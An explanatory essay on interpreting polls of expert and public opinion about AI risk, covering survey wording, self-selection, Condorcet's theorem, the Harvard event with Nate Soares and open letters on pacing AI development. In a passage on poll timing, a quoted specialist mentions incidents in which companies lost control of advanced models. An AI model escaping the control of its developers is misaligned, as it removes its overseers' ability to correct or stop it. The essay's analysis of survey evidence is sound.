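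Bao didn't ask about loss of control, and Field didn't ask about AI's benefits, so their results don't contradict each other. A scientist who believes people will always be able to switch AI off can still expect it to improve health and increase inequality. She would belong to Bao's ambivalent group and share Field's "tool" beliefs. Bao also ran her survey before the release of ChatGPT, which may have changed opinions. To find a real conflict between the studies, someone would have to ask the same people both sets of questions.

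One question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey covered outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

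About 33% of all respondents were optimists who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance (48% of the 68% who were optimists). Since 58% of all respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, optimists made up more than half of that group. This is evidence of uncertainty but not necessarily of ambivalence, because people can be unsure what will happen without having mixed feelings about it. It is also hard to reconcile with two camps that are each certain of the future.

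Disagreement about control seems to matter for policy. Field also asked when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Experts who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, while those who answered "never" averaged 1.8. It seems that better evidence could narrow this disagreement, unless the experts had adjusted their forecasts to suit what they already wanted.

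### The preferred pace of progress

A question with five answers can also produce what looks like an even split. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Grace and colleagues report these answers:

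| Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 27% | 23% | 16% |

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding, so the totals below may be off by a point. An editor could get any of these headlines from them:

| Headline | Basis |
|---|---|
| More AI researchers favour speeding up than slowing down | 39% against 35% |
| Most AI researchers don't favour faster progress | 62% chose the current speed or slower |
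| Two-thirds of AI researchers don't favour a slowdown | 66% chose the current speed or faster |
| Slower progress is AI researchers' most popular choice | 30% chose "somewhat slower", more than any other answer |
| Few AI researchers want a drastic slowdown | 5% chose "much slower" |
| Most AI researchers want little change in pace | 80% chose one of the three middle answers |

All six headlines report the numbers accurately. They differ in which answers the editor added together and in whether people who chose the current speed count as opponents of a slowdown or of a speed-up. The headlines also describe what researchers "favour" or "want", although the question was about optimism. Someone might feel most optimistic about slower progress but oppose every law that could bring it about.

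The 4-point lead for faster progress is weak evidence that more researchers preferred it. A lead has a larger margin of error than a single percentage, because one person switching sides changes the lead by two people. If all 2,778 people in the survey had answered this question, the margin would be about 3 points. But most questions went to only some respondents. With 1,300 answers, the margin would be nearly 5 points, so chance could explain the lead.

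A fair summary would print the answers on both sides and describe the question:

AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 disagreed about which pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Most chose a pace close to the current speed, while 5% chose "much slower" and 16% chose "much faster". The options did not include a halt, and the question was not about any law.

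The date matters because "current speed" meant the speed in 2023. If progress has accelerated since then, someone who still wants the 2023 pace would now have to answer "slower".

If AI Impacts had allowed only two answers, faster or slower, and the people in the middle had split in the same proportion as the rest, the result would have been about 53% to 47%, well within the range of de Garis's votes. But only about a fifth of these researchers chose either extreme, and the rest were at or near the middle.

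### What a majority proves

Suppose a clear majority of the experts surveyed, 60%, say people could keep control of advanced AI. If the sample was random and everyone replied, most experts in the population sampled think so too. That doesn't mean people have a 60% chance of keeping control.

The share of experts who think people will probably keep control can be very different from the experts' average estimate of that chance. Suppose 60 of 100 experts put the chance at 51%, and the other 40 put it at 5%. Asked whether people will probably keep control, 60% would say yes, but the average estimate across all 100 is about 33%. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how confident each expert is, so anyone who wants a probability has to ask for one. Even then, the average only summarizes what the experts believe, and they could all be wrong.

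A majority can still be evidence about the facts. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how a group of voters can be much more reliable than any one of them. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and that an odd number n of people vote on it independently. If each has the same probability p of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

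P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they are a majority.

If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 57% of the time, among 101 about 84%, and among 1,001 about 99.9%. Larger groups do better because individual mistakes tend to cancel out and the small advantage over a coin flip that every voter shares adds up.

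The theorem also implies that a majority can be less reliable than its members. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. So the theorem supports trusting a majority of experts only if we have reason to think each expert is more often right than wrong on that kind of question. AI researchers may well meet this condition when they forecast next year's results on a benchmark, because they can learn from past forecasts. But they have no record of past forecasts to learn from on whether people can control machines more capable than themselves, just as they have none on extinction.

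Independence is just as hard to satisfy. AI researchers read many of the same papers, attend the same conferences and often trained under the same people. If the 101 voters follow five schools of thought of almost equal size, and everyone in a school votes the same way, there are only five independent opinions. If each school is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 59% of the time instead of 84%.

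The meaning of a split result depends heavily on whether people voted independently. Suppose the vote is 60 to 41 and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all 101 people voted independently, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. If they instead belonged to five schools that each voted as a block, and three schools of 20 outvoted the other two, the chance is 55%. The tally alone doesn't show which happened, though asking people what most influenced their view would help. People who have just heard the same lecture share at least one source, the lecturer.

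Discussion among experts can make each of them more accurate but less independent. Suppose 101 people would each be right 55% of the time on their own, and after they talk until they all agree, their shared answer is right 65% of the time. Each person has improved, but a majority vote taken before the discussion would have been right 84% of the time. The first round of a Delphi study records that independent vote.

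Condorcet's argument also requires the question to have a correct answer. Whether people lost control of a particular system will eventually have one, but whether it would be bad if machines succeeded us may not. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements can be true in the way that forecasts can. Even those who think so would have to explain why each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If no answer is correct, a larger majority doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth. It still shows what more people want, which in a democracy may be a separate, good reason to act on it.

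When a question combines a forecast with a value judgement, the majority answer to the whole question can even contradict the majority answers to its parts. Suppose experts fall into three equal groups, and each expert would build advanced AI only if people could control it and its success would be good for humanity.

| | Could people control it? | Would its success be good? | Should humanity build it? |
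|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma. Each expert's answers are consistent, but two-thirds think people could control advanced AI, two-thirds think its success would be good, and two-thirds vote against building it. Supporters of building it could cite the first two majorities, and opponents could cite the third.

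## How reliable audience votes, reader polls and open letters are

People who vote in a lecture hall or on a website, or who sign an open letter, have selected themselves. Such informal polls are cheap and often make the news. One held at Harvard University collected enough data to show where most of its result came from.

### A Harvard audience before and after

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after an event on 11 March 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and others, and the audience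 asked questions for another 13 minutes.

In the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Before the talk, 129 people answered, and 113 answered afterwards. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people, whose median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

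The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, compared with the apparent rise of 20 points. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, a net change of about seven people.

The final figures depend on who came, how the evening changed their views and who stayed to answer. Who came probably mattered most. The audience's mean started 34 points above the 16.2% mean among AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey (their median was 5%), and it rose only 6 points during the evening.

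Not all of the 34 points reflect a difference in opinion, because Harvard's respondents had to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", and AI Impacts' respondents did not. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that governments will intervene, and who puts the risk at 10% if they do and 40% if they don't, would answer 25% to AI Impacts and 40% to Harvard.

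The ranges may also have raised the answers. The middle one was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", and people with no idea tend to choose the middle. In an experiment that Norbert Schwarz and colleagues published in 1985, 16% of Germans reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when that was the highest option, compared with 38% when the options started at two and a half hours. Time probably had less effect, since the researchers' own mean had risen by only about 2 points by December 2024, according to Portfolio.

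Another question allows a cleaner comparison because other pollsters had used the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. At Soares's event, 93% agreed before his talk and 96% agreed afterwards. The 96% doesn't represent opinion at Harvard, because the audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book on human extinction, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

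The evening changed some people's answers. Of the 89, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. If those who switched had moved up or down at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,500 such events. The cause could have been Soares's arguments, the discussion, or a wish to agree with the speaker, which anonymity reduces but doesn't remove. Kestin and Soares had no second audience that heard a different talk, and they report no follow-up weeks later, so it isn't clear what caused the change or whether it lasted.

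Newcomers moved most:

| How much people had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all.

Ten people are too few to show that experts recognized weaknesses in the talk. If they had been as likely to move up as those who had heard "a great deal", there would be an 8% chance that none of the ten did. The downward shift comes from two people. Audience members also rated their own expertise, and only after the event. Someone who had just heard many new arguments might decide that she had known only "a little" before, which would produce part of the pattern by itself.

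Before the talk, people's familiarity with the subject had no clear connection with their estimates. Afterwards, people who were less familiar with the subject gave higher estimates. An organiser who polled the audience only at the end would have found that people who knew more worried less, and might have attributed this to their knowledge, even though the gap had appeared during the talk.

The main results cover 89 people, about half of those who came. Another 40 answered before the talk but not after it, and 24 answered only after it. If the 40 gave much lower estimates before the talk than the 89 did, that would suggest that sceptics left early or stopped answering. Kestin and Soares don't report this comparison. If we treat the final answers of everyone outside the 89 as unknown, the share of the whole audience who finally put the risk at 40% or more could be anywhere from 32% to 83%.

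Both researchers had a stake in the event, since Soares wrote the book and Kestin was the host. But they published the exact questions and warned that the audience was self-selected, which is more than most organisers of such votes do.

### When the only vote comes at the end

De Garis usually polled his audiences once, after his talk, so an even split could have existed before he spoke or resulted from the talk. The Harvard figures give some idea of what a single vote leaves out.

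Correcting for this by taking 6 points off every result would be a mistake, because the right correction would depend on the audience and the speaker. In Soares's audience, newcomers moved by 12 points on average and people who had heard a great deal moved by 3. Soares also argued for one conclusion, while de Garis presented the case for both camps.

People voting late in a talk at least know what they are voting on, which is an advantage over polling people who have never thought about the subject. James Fishkin's "deliberative polls", which political scientists have run since the 1990s, use the same idea. But they offer participants much more than a single talk does. They start with a random sample, give everyone balanced briefing material, let people question experts on different sides, and poll them before and after.

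### Hands, debates and conferences

A show of hands adds pressure to conform. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants followed the actors about 37% of the time, although people who judged the lines alone almost never got them wrong. They conformed much less when they could write their answers down. People are less sure about advanced AI than about the length of a line, so voters have even more reason to check how others are voting first. The lecturer also tends to estimate the count by eye and miss people who abstain.

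Formal debates usually also hold a vote at the start. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked an audience in Toronto whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The audience agreed with the motion by 67% to 33% before the debate and by 64% to 36% afterwards. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though only 36% of the audience sided with them. A newspaper could report either that the sceptics had won or that most of the audience considered AI an existential threat.

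The rule also rewards insincere voting. A supporter of LeCun and Mitchell could help them by voting for the motion at the start and against it at the end. If 3 in every 100 voters had done this, or one in twelve of those who finally voted against the motion, they would have produced the whole swing without anyone changing their mind. The totals can't show whether this happened in Toronto.

Totals also don't show how many people changed their minds. A swing of 3 points could mean that 3% of the audience switched and nobody else did, or that 20% went one way and 17% went the other. Only matched ballots, like those at Harvard, can show which happened. The motion was about a threat, so a vote for it was not a vote to stop AI research.

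Some of the earliest figures on expert opinion also came from conferences. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom collected 35 answers at a 2011 conference in Oxford. Their respondents' median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

People who attend AGI conferences are likely to think AGI is coming. When Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled several groups in 2012 and 2013, the conference attendees gave a median date of 2040, ten years earlier than the most-cited AI authors did. These questionnaires were reasonable first attempts, but they are now mostly of historical interest because AI Impacts has since run larger surveys.

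### A science site's readers

In September 2025, the news site Live Science asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to reach the "singularity", a point at which it surpasses human intelligence and could escape control. Live Science's *There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle* reports 1,787 responses. Of these, 46% wanted to stop AI development now because the risks were too great, and 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. Another 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought the singularity would never come. The article doesn't account for the other 10%.

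The usual margin of error doesn't apply to voters who selected themselves. The result depends on how much more likely one side was to click:

| Readers who wanted to stop AI now were | Their true share of the site's readers |
|---|---|
| Half as likely to vote as other readers | 63% |
| Equally likely | 46% |
| Twice as likely | 30% |
| Three times as likely | 22% |

AI Impacts could look up some traits of the researchers who didn't reply and judge which ratios were plausible. A website has very little information about readers who scrolled past a poll, so it can't rule out any of the ratios in the table. More votes wouldn't help. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, collected about 2.4 million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won with about 61% of the vote.

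The wording also causes problems. The question was about machines beyond human intelligence, but the first answer was about stopping "AI development", which could include chatbots and medical software. Each answer also gave a reason, so a reader who wanted to stop AI because of job losses but didn't fear superintelligence had to choose an answer whose reason she didn't share or vote for something else.

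The headline, which said readers believe it is too late to stop AI, doesn't match the votes either. Most commenters held that view, but the largest group in the poll wanted to stop AI now, and it would be odd to demand that if they thought it was impossible. Commenters are a small and unusual part of those who vote, who are themselves a small and perhaps unusual part of the readers.

### A hundred and three researchers

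A small poll of experts can seem more reliable than a large poll of readers. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most capable models, 15.7% wanted to pause it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

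These percentages are consistent with 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102. The report omits the other 20, who may have wanted faster development or a permanent halt, or may not have answered.

News reports described the same few dozen people's views differently. Playtech wrote that almost 40% of researchers were calling for a slowdown. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported that more than half wanted to ease off. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, wrote that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping" development. In total, 56 people (55%) favoured either a slowdown or a pause. If that is where "more than half" comes from, "stopping" means a temporary pause, and most of the 56 wanted only to slow down.

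Even if Cybernews had polled a random sample, 56 out of 102 would be weak evidence of a majority. The margin of error would be nearly 10 points, and an evenly divided profession would produce a result of 56 or more almost one time in five. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy explains how Cybernews found its participants, how many people it invited or how it worded the question. Cybernews may have invited 120 researchers chosen at random, or 10,000, of whom about 99% didn't answer. Without those facts, the poll shows that at least 56 people who have written AI papers wanted a slower pace or a pause, but it can't support a percentage for AI researchers in general.

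Comparisons over time are riskier still, because the questions and participants differ. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked researchers which pace of AI progress in general would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and it didn't offer a pause. In that survey, 35% preferred slower progress, so a reporter who ignored the different wording could announce a rise of 20 points in three years. The mix of regions also differed. Europeans made up 44% of Cybernews's participants and North Americans 21%, while North Americans were the majority in the AAAI survey.

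The date of a poll can matter as much as the sample. Cybernews asked its questions over nine days, so the answers reflect opinion at one moment in the news. Alliancy notes that the results arrived amid growing tension over AI safety, after Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, about its survey of national security specialists, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models had all happened after the survey closed. She was sure they would have influenced the answers.

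Other answers suggest that the 103 were not unusually alarmed. Nearly half expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and 38% named misuse by people as the greatest danger of the next ten years, compared with 20% who named AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. According to Alliancy, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 41% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years. The match may be a coincidence, since "catastrophe" can mean something much milder. Pollsters can easily check how unusual a small sample is by repeating a question from a large survey word for word.

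With small samples it also helps to report the range of opinion instead of an average. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the risk that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. The highest answers, 60–80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same university, Chalmers in Gothenburg. If all 50 had given a number, those three would have added about 4 points to the average. Others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said there was too little knowledge for any estimate, so an average would have left them out.

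### Why signatures are not votes

An open letter records only agreement, so people who don't sign it are like people who don't answer a survey. If 20,000 people could have signed a letter and 1,386 did, about 7% agreed with it enough to sign. The other 93% could all agree with it or all disagree.

The figure of 20,000 is invented, but 1,386 is the number of employees of leading AI companies listed in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms to slow*, counted more than 1,100 signatories at the letter's launch, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted more than 1,200 a day later. The growth doesn't mean that opinion shifted, because someone who signed in the second week may have agreed all along and only just seen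 the letter.

The letter's signers ask for less than some reports suggested. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools would provide the option of slowing down, and someone who hopes never to use that option could still sign. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* described the letter as a call for the government to help slow the release of the most advanced models.

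Personal comments below the letter show how much its signers differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. These three might well give different answers in a poll on a pause.

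A missing signature doesn't show that someone opposes an open letter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, didn't sign, but in an interview released the same day he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Others may not have seen the letter, may have disliked one sentence, or may prefer to keep their names off the internet. The heads of research at several companies did sign, which may have made it easier for their engineers to sign, or harder to refuse. A signature is stronger evidence of conviction when the signer's employer opposes the text.

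The Statement on Superintelligence, the October 2025 call for a conditional prohibition, has a more varied list of signatories. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported more than 800 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. The signatures show that the demand has support in very different political camps, but not how many people in each camp share it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, released its poll of US adults along with it, and only the poll can support a claim about what share of the public agrees.

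According to Tech Brew, London researchers have complained that a few powerful people drown out the wide range of views among those who research AI. Open letters can make this worse, because reporters tend to quote the best-known signers.

But letters also reach people whom surveys miss. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' team thinks that its latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies. *Pacing the Frontier* lists signatories from this group, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Readers can look them up, which they can't do with anonymous respondents. The list is enough to refute the claim that only outsiders worry about losing control of AI.

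A pollster can measure what share of a group agrees with an open letter by turning the letter into a survey question. The Harvard question on global priorities put a sentence from a 2023 open letter to a sample of US voters, which produced a percentage that counting signatures could not. For *Pacing the Frontier*, a pollster would need a random sample of staff from the companies. Half could see the letter's request and half a version that asks the government to leave the pace to the companies. Comparing their answers would show whether people tended to agree with any statement they were given.

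### A better vote for the price of some card

Besides proving that a view exists, an informal poll can measure how people's opinions changed if the same people vote before and after, as at Harvard. An audience can also take part in a split ballot, which measures how wording affects the answers of the people present, even though they don't represent anyone else. For example, a lecturer could print "despite the risk" on only half of the ballots. With about 95 people in each half, a 20-point difference would probably show up.

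Each person gets a two-part card at the door, with the same number on both halves and the full question and answer options, including "I can't decide". They mark one half and put it in a box before the talk, then do the same with the other half at the end. On the first half they also record how much they know about the subject, because the talk may change how they rate their own knowledge. Someone other than the speaker counts the people in the hall at the start and at the end. Nobody announces the first result until everyone has voted again, and there is no prize for the larger swing.

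Suppose that 120 people come and 100 hand in both halves. These results are invented:

| Vote before the talk | Build afterwards | Don't build afterwards | Can't decide afterwards | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 38 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Don't build | 4 | 33 | 3 | 40 |
| Can't decide | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Total after | 44 | 48 | 8 | 100 |

The vote went from 48–40 for building to 48–44 against it, but only 12 people switched sides, 8 to the side against building and 4 to the side for it. An organiser who had only the totals might overestimate how many people the speaker converted. If each of the 12 had been equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least that uneven would happen about 39% of the time. Half of the 8 votes gained by the side against building came from the undecided, since 7 undecided people joined it and 3 of its voters became undecided. The organiser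 should also report the 20 people who didn't hand in both halves, since they could easily reverse a lead of 4.

### A checklist

These questions apply to any informal poll, and the answers are very different for the Harvard vote and the Cybernews poll.

| Question | Harvard event | Cybernews poll |
|---|---|---|
| Whom could the result describe? | People who came to this talk | Possibly researchers with AI papers, depending on how it recruited them |
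| How did people come to answer? | They chose to attend and then to take the survey | Playtech and Alliancy don't explain |
| How many could have answered but didn't? | About 51 of 180 before and 67 after | Unknown, because neither report gives the number invited |
| Is the exact wording public? | Yes, with all the answer options | The two reports only paraphrase it |
| Do the published answers add up? | Yes, for the 89 people in the main results | No, 20 of about 102 answers on pace are missing |
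| What had people just heard? | Only publicity for the event before the first vote, an hour of discussion before the second | Whatever was in the news from 1 to 9 October |
| Who ran it? | The speaker and the moderator | A publication that can use the results as news |
| What can one safely claim? | These 89 people's mean estimate rose by about 6 points that evening | At least 56 published researchers wanted a slower pace or a pause |

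The invitation, the number of people who received it and the full questionnaire would fill most of the gaps in what is known about the Cybernews poll. If Cybernews invited a random sample and most of them replied, the 55% would deserve far more attention than it does now.
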